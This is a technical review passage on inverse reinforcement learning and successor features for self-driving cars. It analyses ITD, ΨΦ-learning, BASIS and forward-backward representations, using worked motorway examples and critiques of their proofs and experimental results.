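*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also clones the driver first and then solves a Bellman equation, but a person must choose the shaping in advance. They do this by fixing the average reward in every state, for instance by setting one action's reward to 0 everywhere, which leaves exactly one reward that fits.

The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of that declaration. If the calm driver has a 27% chance of pulling out at each step and keeping lane is assumed always to earn 0, the method assigns pulling out a reward of about +1.8. Because keeping lane then earns the same behind the lorry as on the open road, the method has to attribute the benefit of driving faster to the lane change.

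A second source of data can replace the assumption that one action has zero reward. The same paper tested this in a simulation with 20 actions, using a separate sample of states and outcomes to estimate the average reward in each state. With 5,000 trajectories in that sample, the mean squared error of the recovered reward was 0.210, compared with 0.443 for the version that relied on the assumption. The assumption was true in this simulation, so the gain came from the additional data. Applying this to driving would require collecting outcomes that measure what the driver values, such as ratings of each stretch of a journey.

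The paper also shows that, as long as the traffic and the discount factor stay the same, every reward that fits the driver gives the same difference in value between any two policies. The logarithm of the cloned probabilities is one such reward. For a single driver on familiar roads, step two therefore adds nothing to the comparison of policies beyond what cloning provides, and any advantage of ITD has to come from what several drivers share.

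### Gaps in the proof

The derivation subtracts the value of the next step that occurred, but r̂ depends only on the current state and action. If the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, no single r̂ satisfies the equation every time, so the loss cannot fall to zero, although the proof assumes it does.

Suppose the hurried driver earns −1 for pulling out, which leads to a free lane worth 10 nine times in ten and a jam worth 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, pulling out is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. To satisfy the equation, the reward must be 7.1 − 9 = −1.9 when the lane is free and 7.1 when it is jammed. Weighted by probability, these average −1, the true reward, which minimising the squared error would recover. But the published loss uses the length of the error without squaring it, and for a single number the median minimises that loss. The inferred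 reward would be −1.9, nearly twice as negative as the true one.

With a squared error the theorem survives in a weaker form, in which the shaping contains an average over next states:

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a)/ν + F(s) − γE[F(s′)]

The average is specific to the recorded traffic. In other traffic, where pulling out leads to a jam half the time, the terms in F no longer cancel, and the inferred reward may favour different driving.

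*Basis for Intentions* (2022), a later method for IRL with successor features, defines cumulants on the next state as well. If ITD did the same, it could satisfy the equation in both cases by assigning −1.9 to reaching the free lane and +7.1 to landing in the jam, which is an extreme form of S′-redistribution. These values are harmless while the odds stay at nine to one, but they would give a car that could influence those odds an incentive to seek jams.

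The proof also depends on how drivers judge their own future choices. ITD compares each step with the action that the driver took next, so it values the next situation at the average over the driver's actual choices. Skalse and colleagues describe two other common models. A Boltzmann-rational driver values the future as if every later choice will be the best one, and a maximum-causal-entropy driver adds a bonus for keeping choices random. For an action that brings the calm driver up behind the lorry, where the two options are worth 4 and 3, the models differ as follows:

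| Driver's view of later choices | Value of the next situation | Error in ITD's reward (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| As random as now | 3.73 | 0 |
| Always the best | 4 | +0.24 |
| Random, with a bonus for randomness | 4.31 | +0.52 |

Filos and colleagues' main text uses the driver's own values, as in the top row, but their proof refers to the optimal values. If real drivers resemble either of the lower rows, ITD overstates the reward for actions that lead to situations where the driver is undecided. For the bottom row, the error would reach about 2 per step when nine actions are equally likely, which is twice the hurried driver's reward for a step at full speed. A good fit to the recordings would not reveal the error, because under the maximum-entropy model any policy that gives every action some probability is exactly optimal for some reward. People also depart from all three models in ways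 that adjusting the temperature cannot correct.

The proof also does not show whether sharing cumulants across drivers reduces the ambiguity. For several drivers, it repeats the single-driver argument and gives each driver a separate shaping function Fᵏ, even though they all use the same cumulants Φ. The conclusion still holds for each driver if some Φ fits all of them, and the true cumulants do.

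It can, if there are more drivers than cumulants. A third driver might have weights halfway between those of the hurried and calm drivers, (1, −3.5, −2). Two cumulants are enough for all three drivers, one for lane changes and one that combines progress with closeness. The third driver's reward then has to be the average of the other two, so if F in the free lane is 0 for the hurried driver and −7 for the calm one, it has to be −3.5 for the third. With three cumulants, this restriction disappears because each driver can have a separate cumulant equal to their shaped reward, with a weight of 1 on it and 0 on the others. Both losses are then as low as they can go, apart from the penalty on w, and the drivers share no cumulants.

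In at least two of their environments, Filos and colleagues used too many cumulants for this argument to apply. They used four for demonstrators that pursued coins of two colours in a grid world, and 64 for three demonstrators in a video game. Any sharing there must have come from the network, which processes all drivers' states through common layers, or from the penalty and the course of training.

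### What cloning leaves open

Cloning constrains Ψ only through its product with w. For the hurried driver, with weights (1, −1, −2), adding 2 to both progress and lane changes does not change the value. A network could therefore store (11.6, 3, 0.3) for overtaking, which counts three lane changes when the car makes one, and still predict the driver's choices perfectly. With eight cumulants, Ψ can vary in seven independent directions without changing the value for a given driver.

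The consistency loss has to determine them, but it can't do so with only one driver. Φ can absorb the error by changing to (2.6, 3, 0.3) for pulling out, which still gives a reward of 2.6 − 3 − 0.6 = −1.

A second driver makes the error easier to detect. If the calm driver shares these cumulants, the difference between overtaking and staying becomes (5.6, 3, −0.7). With the calm driver's true weights, the chance of overtaking would drop from 27% to about 1 in 60,000. Raising the weight on lane changes from −6 to about −2.7 restores the 27%, but it makes the prediction for a full overtaking lane wrong. If the cumulants there are correct, the driver should pull out about once in 1,500 encounters, but the model now predicts once in 54. The open directions therefore depend on having different drivers and varied scenes. Even then, a consistent mixture of all the cumulants, of the kind described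 earlier, would not be detectable.

*Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (2024) proves that when Φ and Ψ are learned together, the consistency loss can reach its minimum with constant cumulants. For example, if a cumulant is 1 at every step and γ is 0.9, its discounted total is 10 for every action, and the mismatch is zero. The cloning loss keeps ITD's cumulants from all becoming constant, because the model can predict drivers' choices only if values differ between actions. But a cumulant to which no observed driver gives any weight could still become constant without raising either loss, and Φ would then not represent that quantity for an ego-agent or passenger who cared about it.

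### How well the inferred rewards worked

Filos and colleagues tested the inferred reward by training a new agent on it and measuring how much true reward the agent collected, because a shaped reward cannot be checked by comparing its values directly with those of the true reward. They divided the agent's total by the return of the same kind of agent trained on the true reward, so a perfect score is 1.0.

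The tests used three environments. In Roundabout, part of highway-env, the other cars leave at the first or second exit. CoinGrid is a 7 × 7 grid with coloured coins, and FruitBot is a video game in which the agent's only input is the screen image.

ITD used recordings alone, with no experience from the ego-agent. One comparison method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), also infers a reward. Behavioural cloning and soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), which combines imitation with reinforcement learning, learn a policy directly. The table gives the mean and standard error over three runs:

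| Method | Infers a reward | Roundabout | CoinGrid | FruitBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITD | Yes | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.35 ± 0.04 |
| GAIL | Yes | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.73 ± 0.02 | 0.31 ± 0.02 |
| SQIL | No | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.05 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |
| Behavioural cloning | No | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.06 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |

Roundabout is the only driving task of the three, and its result is the strongest. ITD beat cloning there by 0.11, about five times the standard error of the difference. Its lead over GAIL was larger, at 0.15, but less certain, because GAIL's results varied more between runs. In CoinGrid and FruitBot, ITD led GAIL by about one standard error, which is too small to distinguish from chance with three runs. In FruitBot, cloning had the highest average, and every method stayed below 40% of the attainable return.

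Filos and colleagues told all four methods which task each demonstration belonged to, so ITD had no advantage in the information available. But the new agents drove in the same simulated environment that produced the recordings, where shaping does no harm. A score of 0.92 shows that the inferred reward leads to good driving on that roundabout, but not that the one-step rewards are right or would work on another road.

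ITD predicted drivers' actions about as well as cloning did. On Roundabout recordings held back from training, both predicted a little over 80% of the other cars' actions. This fits the theory, because ITD's first step is a form of cloning. ITD did better than cloning when a new agent optimised the inferred reward, possibly because the reward let the agent recover from situations in which a cloned policy has no examples to copy.

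### How many cumulants to learn

Filos and colleagues varied the number of cumulants and found that performance suffered when there were too few to express how the drivers' rewards differed. Once there were enough, adding more made little difference. They chose the smallest number that performed well in each environment: 8 for Highway, 4 for CoinGrid and 64 for FruitBot.

Filos and colleagues mapped the learned cumulants over the CoinGrid grid to see what each one represented. One responded mainly to red coins, one to green and one to yellow, and the fourth also responded to yellow. This is encouraging because nothing in the algorithm specified that colour mattered. However, the duplicate shows that the penalty did not remove every redundant cumulant. They published no such maps for the eight motorway cumulants, so it is unclear whether any of them corresponds to speed, lane or following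 distance. The scripted motorway drivers differed in exactly those three preferences, so eight cumulants seem to be more than necessary.

A team working with recorded traffic would have to choose the number of cumulants without a true reward to score against. It could test how well each choice predicts the actions of known drivers on new stretches of road, but a model with a separate cumulant for every driver could also do well on that test. A stricter test would be to freeze Φ, fit only the weights and successor features of drivers whose recordings were not used to learn it, and measure how many recordings of each new driver the model needs to predict accurately.

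## Using other drivers' inferred behaviour to learn faster

ITD gives a car a model of each driver it has observed, but the car's aims seldom match any of theirs exactly. Filos and colleagues built ITD as one half of a larger method, ΨΦ-learning (pronounced "sci-fi"), in which the car learns by trial and error and uses the other drivers' successor features to learn faster.

The ego-agent receives a reward at every step, and only the observed drivers' rewards are missing. Someone therefore still has to write the ego-agent's reward or obtain it another way, such as from passengers' ratings, and it could have the same faults that Knox and colleagues found in published rewards. The other choices a person has to make are the same as in ITD. The algorithm learns Φ, every Ψ and every preference vector, including the ego-agent's own.

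### The learning loop

At every step of a drive, the ego-agent does the following:

1. It finds the preference vector w_ego for which Φ(s,a)ᵀw_ego comes closest to the rewards it has received so far. This is a regression of rewards on cumulants.
2. It multiplies each observed driver's Ψ, and its own, by w_ego. This gives a value for each action under each driver's way of driving.
3. It takes the action with the highest value, which is the GPI rule.
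4. It stores the state, action, reward and next state. It can also store what the cars around it did.

When the drive ends, the algorithm runs ITD on the recordings, adjusts Φ to fit the ego-agent's rewards more closely, and updates the ego-agent's Ψ by temporal difference learning.

Suppose the car has driven behind a lorry, pulled out once and driven in a free lane, and its rewards for these steps were 0.4, −2 and 1. With the cumulants used earlier, the regression solves three equations:

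0.6w₁ + 0.1w₃ = 0.4
0.6w₁ + w₂ + 0.3w₃ = −2
w₁ = 1

The solution is w_ego = (1, −2, −2), which lies between the hurried driver's preferences and the calm driver's. Staying behind the lorry has Ψ = (6, 0, 1) and is worth 4 to the ego-agent. Overtaking, as the hurried driver does, has Ψ = (9.6, 1, 0.3) and is worth 7. The ego-agent can therefore choose to overtake before it has learned the results of overtaking from its own driving.

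Sharing Φ also removes part of the ambiguity in ITD. A reward inferred from recordings alone can contain arbitrary shaping, but Φᵀw_ego has to match the rewards the ego-agent received. This fixes one weighted sum of the cumulants in the situations the car has visited, though the rewards inferred for the other drivers can still contain shaping.

A remaining weakness is that the consistency loss covers only the actions an observed driver took. For other actions, training constrains Ψ only through its product with that driver's own weights. If the calm driver, with weights (1, −6, −2), never overtook in some situation, a network could store (15.6, 2, 0.3) for overtaking there instead of the correct (9.6, 1, 0.3). Both are worth 3 to the calm driver, but to the ego-agent the wrong entry is worth 11 and the correct one 7. Taking a maximum over drivers tends to select such overestimates. Filos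 and colleagues counter this by training two networks for each Ψ and acting on the lower estimate, which helps unless both networks make the same mistake.

### What the performance bound guarantees

Barreto and colleagues' bound on GPI assumes known cumulants. Filos and colleagues extended it to learned ones. Let w′ be the ego-agent's preference vector and w_j that of the most similar observed driver. The value lost by acting on the observed drivers' successor features, compared with the best possible policy, is then at most

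2/(1 − γ) × [Φ_max‖w′ − w_j‖ + 2δ_r + ‖w′‖δ_Ψ + δ_r/(1 − γ)]

Here δ_r is the largest error in any one-step reward and δ_Ψ is the error in the successor features. With γ = 0.9, the outer factor is 20. Reward error enters the bound twice, because it distorts the comparison between the ego-agent's reward and the driver's (2δ_r) and because it accumulates over all future steps (δ_r/(1 − γ), or 10δ_r). The bound therefore multiplies δ_r by 20 × 12 = 240.

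The table applies the bound to the ego-agent above, with the hurried driver as the nearest match and invented errors:

| Source of loss | Size | Multiplier at γ = 0.9 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between preferences | 1 | 20 × Φ_max ≈ 24 | 24 |
| Reward error | 0.01 | 240 | 2.4 |
| Successor-feature error | 0.1 | 20 × ‖w′‖ = 60 | 6 |

The total is about 32, while this agent would lose only 3 by staying behind the lorry permanently. The bound shows that demonstrations are useful when the drivers have similar preferences and the models of them are accurate, but it is too loose to certify a car.

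An engineer also could not calculate the bound from recordings, because δ_r depends on the drivers' true rewards. The distance term can also be too large, because ITD infers a driver's reward only up to scale and shaping, whereas the ego-agent's preference vector comes from real rewards. Two agents with identical aims can therefore have different preference vectors, which inflates the bound even though the driver's behaviour would suit the ego-agent perfectly.

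The bound gives no guarantee for the motorway experiments, because their γ of 1.0 makes 1/(1 − γ) infinite. FruitBot used a γ of 0.999, for which the bound multiplies reward error by about two million, and only CoinGrid used 0.9.

### Three kinds of motorway traffic

Filos and colleagues tested ΨΦ-learning in the Highway simulator, where the ego-agent observed the states and actions of the five nearest cars as it drove. The cars' scripted policies were close to optimal for their goals. They compared ΨΦ-learning with behavioural cloning, SQIL and deep Q-learning (DQN), which learns from the ego-agent's rewards alone. A fourth method, DQN with auxiliary cloning, also learns to predict the other drivers' actions. This can improve the network's internal representation, but the predictions are not used directly to choose actions.

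| Scenario | Other cars | Best methods | ΨΦ-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same goal | Share the ego-agent's objective | Cloning and SQIL learn fastest | Competitive, and ahead of DQN with auxiliary cloning |
| Unhelpful drivers | Stand still, while the ego-agent must speed up and reach a particular lane | Both versions of DQN | Keeps pace with DQN, while cloning and SQIL do badly |
| Mixed goals | Differ in target speed, preferred lane and following distance | ΨΦ-learning | Clearly ahead of every other method |

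Filos and colleagues point out that the mixed scenario is the closest to real traffic. Copying works well when all drivers have the same goal, but a cloned policy has no way to select which of several drivers the ego-agent should follow. ΨΦ-learning makes that selection at every step by scoring each driver's behaviour by the ego-agent's own preferences.

The same mechanism explains the result with stationary cars. A parked car makes no progress, so its Ψ has little value to an agent rewarded for speeding up. Once the ego-agent's own Ψ predicts a higher value, GPI follows that instead. *ΨΦ-Learning*, a set of conference slides by Filos, Lyle and colleagues, lists this "graceful fallback" to ordinary reinforcement learning as a theorem. The bound above does not establish it, since the bound grows as the drivers' preferences move away from the ego-agent's. The older guarantee for GPI comes closer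 to doing so, because the ego-agent's own policy is among those GPI compares, but each overestimated Ψ weakens that guarantee. The experiment is better evidence for the fallback, though a parked car is easier to reject than a driver who brakes late and usually avoids a crash.

Filos and colleagues ran each method three times, and the learning curves cover on the order of 10,000 steps. They tuned the hyperparameters for DQN, taking the best of 32 trials, and reused them for ΨΦ-learning, so the tuning did not favour their method. However, they did not run ΨΦ-learning without GPI, so its lead in mixed traffic could come from borrowing other drivers' policies, from the shared cumulants, or from both.

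Results were similar in FruitBot, where the ego-agent learned from screen images alone. It watched one player that collected everything, one that avoided fruit and one that acted at random. ΨΦ-learning again outperformed cloning, SQIL and two reinforcement learning methods, even though the random player demonstrated no useful behaviour.

### Predicting other drivers with the ego-agent's experience

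Learning from the ego-agent's own driving also helps predict what other drivers will do. In the Roundabout test where cloning and ITD each predicted a little over 80% of other drivers' actions, the full ΨΦ-learning algorithm, which also learned from the ego-agent's driving on a series of tasks, predicted about 95%.

Filos and colleagues attribute the improvement to better cumulants. Cloning fits the training recordings well but cannot use the ego-agent's experience. In ΨΦ-learning, that experience improves Φ, and the consistency loss passes the improvement on to every observed driver's Ψ. Another possible cause is that all parts of the model share their early layers, which are trained on a wider range of traffic once the ego-agent starts to drive. Either way, ΨΦ-learning had more data than cloning, so the 15-point gap does not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

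The test recordings also came from drivers whose other recordings the model had already seen. A car on a motorway mostly has to predict the behaviour of drivers it has not encountered before, which is harder.

### A new goal after one episode

If Φ already covers what matters for a new goal, the agent needs only a new w_ego. Filos and colleagues tested this in CoinGrid, where the demonstrators collected either red or green coins. They gave a trained ego-agent new combinations of rewards and penalties for the two colours, and allowed it 0, 1 or 100 further episodes to adapt. The maximum score is 1.0.

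| New task | Method | 0 episodes | 1 episode | 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green rewarded | ΨΦ-learning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| | SQIL | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One rewarded, the other penalised | ΨΦ-learning | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| | SQIL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Both penalised | ΨΦ-learning | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| | SQIL | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

ΨΦ-learning adapted to every task within one episode. SQIL had not adapted after one episode but had after 100, and it was not tested in between, so the number it needed is unknown. With no episodes, ΨΦ-learning scored well below the maximum on three of the four tasks.

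A single episode can be enough because w_ego has only four entries in CoinGrid, and every step supplies an equation for them. However, the episode must include the events whose weights are being learned. A commute without any overtaking, for example, would leave a car's weight on lane changes undetermined. The new goal must also be a weighted sum of the existing cumulants. The CoinGrid tasks met this condition by design, because they recombined colours that the demonstrators had already pursued. A passenger's dislike of driving beside lorries would be harder to learn if no observed driver had minded it.

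### One set of successor features per driver

Like ITD, ΨΦ-learning is limited by how it grows with the number of drivers. Each driver adds roughly 200,000 parameters, based on the layer sizes that Filos and colleagues list for Highway and assuming one output for each combination of nine actions and eight cumulants. A thousand drivers would need about 200 million parameters, compared with 8,000 for their preference vectors. The car would also have to compare 9,000 driver-action pairs at every step, and the more estimates GPI compares, the more likely it is to pick one that is too high.

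They propose using the single-network approximator of Borsa and colleagues. *Universal Successor Features for Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already used a shared model to avoid the same growth when an agent faces many goals. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) describes a version that infers the task by regressing rewards on features, as ΨΦ-learning does, and then passes the result to one network. *Basis for Intentions* also shares one set of successor features across tasks, but learns them from tasks with known rewards.

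A network shared across observed drivers predicts the same behaviour for everyone with the same preferences. A novice and an expert may both want to overtake smoothly, but the novice's Ψ should have a higher value for closeness to other cars. Separate networks can represent that difference, while a shared network would need skill as an additional input.

A more recent method, *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (Zheng, Park and colleagues, 2025), also drops the driver labels. It learns from recordings by many unidentified users with different aims. One network, the encoder, infers a vector z, which represents the user's intention, from a single step of a recording. Another network takes z and the preceding state and action, and generates states that the user might reach later. Training the two together makes z encode whatever helps predict those later states. The model's size therefore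 doesn't depend on how many people contributed recordings.

The method does not store cumulants or a preference vector. When a reward becomes available, the method samples 16 future states for a given action and intention, averages their rewards and divides by 1 − γ to get the action value. If the average reward is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, the value is 8. The reward can be any function of the state, so it does not have to be a weighted sum of cumulants.

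Because z can take infinitely many values, Zheng and colleagues replace GPI's maximum over policies with a softer version, which trains one value function by giving more weight to higher estimates. In a test on two tasks, this performed 44% better than ordinary GPI over 32 sampled intentions and varied much less between runs. Across 40 simulated robot tasks, the whole method's median improvement in returns over alternative pre-training methods was 1.8 times, and it raised success rates by 36%. The eight alternatives did not include ΨΦ-learning, and none of the tasks involved driving.

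For driving, the main difficulty is what z would represent. The method assumes that two consecutive steps share an intention, but not that a whole recording does. In a robot task of moving a block, the inferred intentions formed separate clusters for picking it up and putting it down, which are stages of one job. On a motorway, z might distinguish overtaking from following without distinguishing a hurried driver from a calm one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that pairs of steps may not always capture the intention behind a full recording. Their method removes the growth with the number of drivers, but it gives up the stable description of each driver that a preference vector provides.

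### Drivers who respond to the car

Filos and colleagues also state as a limit that they did not study strategic settings, in which each driver's best action depends on what the others expect. ΨΦ-learning treats surrounding cars as part of the environment, so an observed driver's Ψ includes those cars' average response to that driver.

This can fail when a car merges. Suppose moving into a gap is worth 5 if the driver behind makes room and −20 if that driver closes the gap, and waiting is worth 0. If people made room for the observed drivers nine times out of ten, merging is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, so the car merges. But people may treat a self-driving car differently once they notice it always backs off. If they make room only half the time, merging is worth −7.5. The preferences are the same, but the stored Ψ is wrong because it describes how people responded to the observed drivers.

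Amatya, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games*, extended successor features to games in which two players take turns and one player's gain is the other's loss. They store Ψ for each combination of state, own action a and opponent's reply b, and choose

a = argmax_a min_b min_i Ψ_i(s,a,b)ᵀw

where i numbers the stored policies. Ordinary GPI takes the best value across policies, whereas this rule takes the worst, after assuming the most damaging reply. The guarantee is weaker to match. Apart from estimation error, it promises a result at least as good as the worst stored policy, while GPI's guarantee refers to the best one.

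They tested the rule on a 5 × 5 grid in which a robber tries to reach an exit before a police officer catches him. After the exit moved to a nearby square, the transferred values differed from the reference values by 0.07 before any retraining, compared with 0.535 for a standard minimax learner starting afresh. For the exit furthest from the original, the transferred values had a smaller initial advantage, differing by 0.621 against the standard learner's 0.87. After 1,000 episodes the standard learner was closer, at 0.128 against 0.319. The reference values came from the standard learner after 2,000 episodes, which favours it in the 1,000-episode comparison.

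This only partly relaxes the strategic limit. Amatya and colleagues supplied the features and weights, so their players inferred nothing from demonstrations. Traffic is also not zero-sum, since both drivers want to avoid a crash. In the merging example, the worst reply to merging carries a penalty of 20 and waiting carries none, so a car that plans for the worst reply would wait no matter how often other drivers made room. A useful extension to driving would need to infer what the other driver wants and then predict that driver's reply, which is closer to what ITD was designed for.

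### The value of learning faster

Learning speed is a weaker argument for ΨΦ-learning than it was in 2021, because the motorway experiments measured it in a simulator, where practice now costs very little. Gigaflow's self-play training showed this, and it used no demonstrations.

Learning from observed drivers should help more on real roads than in simulation, because real mistakes are dangerous and every passing car provides an example to learn from. But the simulator gave Filos and colleagues' ego-agent the exact state and action of each neighbouring car, as well as the identity of its driver. A real car would have to estimate what the other driver could see and which action they chose, often from a few seconds of partly blocked view, and errors in those estimates would directly affect the inferred Ψ.

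## Learning the features before seeing any demonstration

ITD has to learn Φ, Ψ and w from the same few choices, and a few seconds of watching another car provide very little data for this. Much of what it has to learn is about roads rather than the individual driver. A car can learn in advance how much progress it makes by overtaking and how close it gets to other cars in the process. If Φ and Ψ already cover the preferences that drivers are likely to have, the car needs to learn little more than a new w for each new driver. In the lorry example, it would estimate three numbers instead of training a network.

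### Practising on tasks with known rewards

Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine tested this idea in *Basis for Intentions* with a method they named BASIS. An agent first practises several tasks in a simulator. The roads and traffic work the same way in every task, but each task has its own reward function, and the agent receives the rewards. All tasks share Φ and Ψ, and each has its own w. Training minimises three losses:

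Value loss: E‖Ψ(s,a)ᵀw − r − γ softmax_b Ψ(s′,b)ᵀw‖
Reward loss: E‖Φ(s,a)ᵀw − r‖
Consistency loss: E‖Ψ(s,a) − Φ(s,a) − γΨ(s′,a′)‖

The value loss trains the agent to do well at the current task. Its softmax is a soft maximum over the next actions b, so it values later choices as a maximum-causal-entropy driver would. The reward loss trains the cumulants and weights to reproduce the rewards the agent received. The consistency loss is the same as in ITD, except that it adjusts only Ψ, because real rewards already determine Φ.

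After the practice phase, BASIS receives demonstrations without rewards. It copies Φ and Ψ from the practice phase and starts the new driver's w at the average of the training preferences. It then adjusts w and Ψ with the cloning and consistency losses, as ITD does, but keeps Φ frozen. Ψ has to change because the new driver's policy may differ from any the agent has practised.

Suppose the agent has practised with the hurried driver's weights, (1, −1, −2), and the calm driver's, (1, −6, −2). Their average, (1, −3.5, −2), predicts that a new driver will overtake the lorry 82% of the time. If the driver overtakes only half the time, a weight of −5 on lane changes would explain it. Gradient descent from the average, with Ψ fixed, instead changes each weight in proportion to that cumulant's entry in the difference between overtaking and staying, (3.6, 1, −0.7), and arrives at about (0.63, −3.6,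 −1.9). These weights also predict 50%, but they describe a driver who differs from the average mainly in caring less about progress, rather than in minding lane changes more. Pre-training reduces the amount of data needed, but the car still needs observations of the driver in varied scenes.

Freezing Φ removes some of the ambiguity in ITD. A network can no longer store three lane changes for a manoeuvre that contains one and then alter Φ to match. Arbitrary shaping is also harder to fit, because the inferred reward has to be a weighted sum of cumulants that the agent learned from real rewards. But some ambiguity remains. For motorway driving, Abdulhai and colleagues used 64 cumulants and ten training tasks, and ten tasks can fix at most ten independent weighted sums of the cumulants. A new driver's w can still vary in the other 54 directions, where the training rewards did not constrain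 what Φ measures.

### Results on the motorway and the roundabout

The driving tests used the Highway and Roundabout environments of highway-env. In Highway, a three-lane motorway, the rewards covered a target speed, a target distance to the car in front, a preferred lane and avoiding collisions. The demonstrator's combination of these preferences, such as keeping a distance of 10 at 28 m/s (about 100 km/h), did not appear in practice. In Roundabout, the car had to merge while holding a particular speed and distance.

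Abdulhai and colleagues compared BASIS with IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns action values directly from demonstrations, and with inverse Q-learning, which recovers a reward. A third comparison method used the same networks as BASIS but was pre-trained on other drivers' demonstrations instead of on rewards. The main measure was the gap between the demonstrator's return and the learned policy's return under the true reward. Over ten runs, BASIS had the smallest gap in both environments for every number of demonstrations, and it needed less than a third of the data to beat the best result from any other method.

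BASIS also inferred rewards that were closer to the true ones. In Highway, its error after a single demonstration was already lower than any other method achieved. In a test of lane preference, BASIS kept to the demonstrator's preferred left lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for IQ-Learn. The other two methods used the three lanes almost equally.

These comparisons count only demonstrations and leave out BASIS's earlier driving practice in the simulator, which used rewards closely related to the demonstrator's. IQ-Learn and inverse Q-learning had no such practice. Demonstrations from people cost more than simulated practice, so needing fewer of them is often worth the extra practice, but the comparisons don't show that BASIS learns more from each demonstration. Its absolute results were also modest in at least one test, a fruit-picking grid where its return was still 15 below the demonstrator's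 40 after 10,000 demonstrations.

Two ablations separate the effects of pre-training and successor features. The first skipped pre-training and learned successor features from demonstrations alone. In Highway it matched or beat all three rivals, so much of BASIS's lead over them there cannot come from pre-training. In the more complex Roundabout, it did badly. The second ablation pre-trained with DQN instead of successor features, then cloned the demonstrator's behaviour. In Roundabout it beat inverse Q-learning and the rival pre-trained on demonstrations. Full BASIS outperformed both ablations in every environment. Pre-training therefore seems to matter most where demonstrations alone teach too little about how the traffic behaves.

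### Explicit rewards by another door

A designer had to invent the ten training tasks and write a reward for each. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge this as the method's limitation, because the tasks have to be relevant to the drivers who appear later. They expect Φ to transfer when the new driver's task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. Even then, transfer can depend on how the designer wrote the reward formulas.

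For example, suppose the agent has practised at target speeds of 24 and 32 m/s, and the new driver prefers 28. If the reward is minus the squared error, averaging the two gives

−½[(v − 24)² + (v − 32)²] = −(v − 28)² − 16

This is the new driver's reward apart from a constant, so equal weights on the two old rewards describe the driver perfectly. If the reward is instead minus the absolute error, the average of the two old rewards is −4 at every speed from 24 to 32 m/s, so it does not favour 28 m/s over any other speed in that range. Both formulas are reasonable ways to write "hold the target speed", but only the first lets the agent generalise from two tasks to a third.

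Designing a range of rewards is arguably easier than designing the right one. Nobody has to decide how much a lane change should count against progress, as long as the training tasks include both drivers who mind lane changes a lot and drivers who hardly mind them. This avoids hand-tuning the weights, but the reward can still lack a term that matters. *TerraTransfer*, for example, uses random weights but adds a hand-designed penalty on excessive lane changes to the terms it takes from Gigaflow.

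### Pre-training without a list of rewards

Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, do not need the list. They build on the successor measure, a version of Dayan's successor representation for continuous states. For a policy π, M^π(s,a,X) is the expected discounted time that the car spends in a set of states X after taking action a in state s. For any reward that depends only on the state, the action value is the sum over states of the time spent in each state multiplied by the reward there.

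Storing M directly is impossible on a real road, so the method splits it into two learned networks:

M^{π_z}(s,a,ds′) ≈ F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s′)ρ(ds′)

The forward network F describes where an action leads, the backward network B describes the state that the car reaches, and ρ is the distribution of states in the training data. The task vector z identifies a task and the policy for it. Given a reward function r, the method computes

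z = E_ρ[r(s)B(s)] and Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)ᵀz

and takes the action with the highest Q. Since F and B have already learned from recorded experience, a new reward requires only an average.

As a simple example, suppose the motorway has only two states, behind the lorry and in the free lane, and each makes up half of the training data. B is (1, 0) behind the lorry and (0, 1) in the free lane. With γ = 0.9, staying behind the lorry forever gives ten discounted steps there. F is therefore (20, 0), since 20 × 1 × 0.5 = 10. For overtaking, F is (0, 20). If the rewards are 0.6 behind the lorry and 1 in the free lane, then z = (0.3, 0.5), so staying has a value of 20 × 0.3 = 6 and overtaking has a value of 20 × 0.5 = 10.

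The arithmetic resembles Ψᵀw for a good reason. Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, note that F contains the successor features of the cumulants

Φ(s) = C⁻¹B(s), where C = E_ρ[B(s)B(s)ᵀ]

and z then takes the place of w. The main difference is that training finds Φ from the way states follow one another, without a designer's list or any reward signal.

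*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) presents this as a solution to two problems of successor features, the need to design Φ beforehand and the restriction to weighted sums of its features. It solves the first, but the second remains in practice because F and B have a fixed number of entries, and the weighted sum Φ(s)ᵀz is only the least-squares fit to the reward. For driving, the features that drop out could be important. F and B are trained to reproduce where the car spends its time, and a near miss that lasts half a second changes this very little. A small model might therefore leave out near misses, although passengers care about them a great deal.

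Training also still uses rewards, although nobody writes them. The algorithm repeatedly samples a vector z from a distribution that a person chooses, and learns a policy for the reward that z implies. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* therefore calls the method "pseudo reward-free".

### Inferring a task vector from one recording

Researchers call a model of this kind, with a policy ready for every z, a behaviour foundation model. To imitate a driver, it needs the z whose policy drives as that driver did. Pirotta and colleagues compute it in several ways. The simplest is to average B over the states in the demonstration:

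z = (1/n) × [B(s₁) + B(s₂) + … + B(s_n)]

This is the z for a reward that is highest in states the demonstrator visited often relative to how often they appear in the training data. In the two-state example, a driver who spends three steps behind the lorry and seven in the free lane gets z = (0.3, 0.7). Staying is then worth 6 and overtaking 14, so the car overtakes. The formula doesn't use the driver's actions, which is useful because a car can observe where other vehicles go but not how their drivers use the pedals.

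If the driver's actions are available, gradient descent can search for the z that makes them most likely. This is behavioural cloning that fits only the few numbers in z instead of a whole network, and it can choose only among policies that are approximately optimal for some reward. Another variant matches the driver's successor features. A fourth chooses a new z at each step to aim for the state that the driver reached ten steps later.

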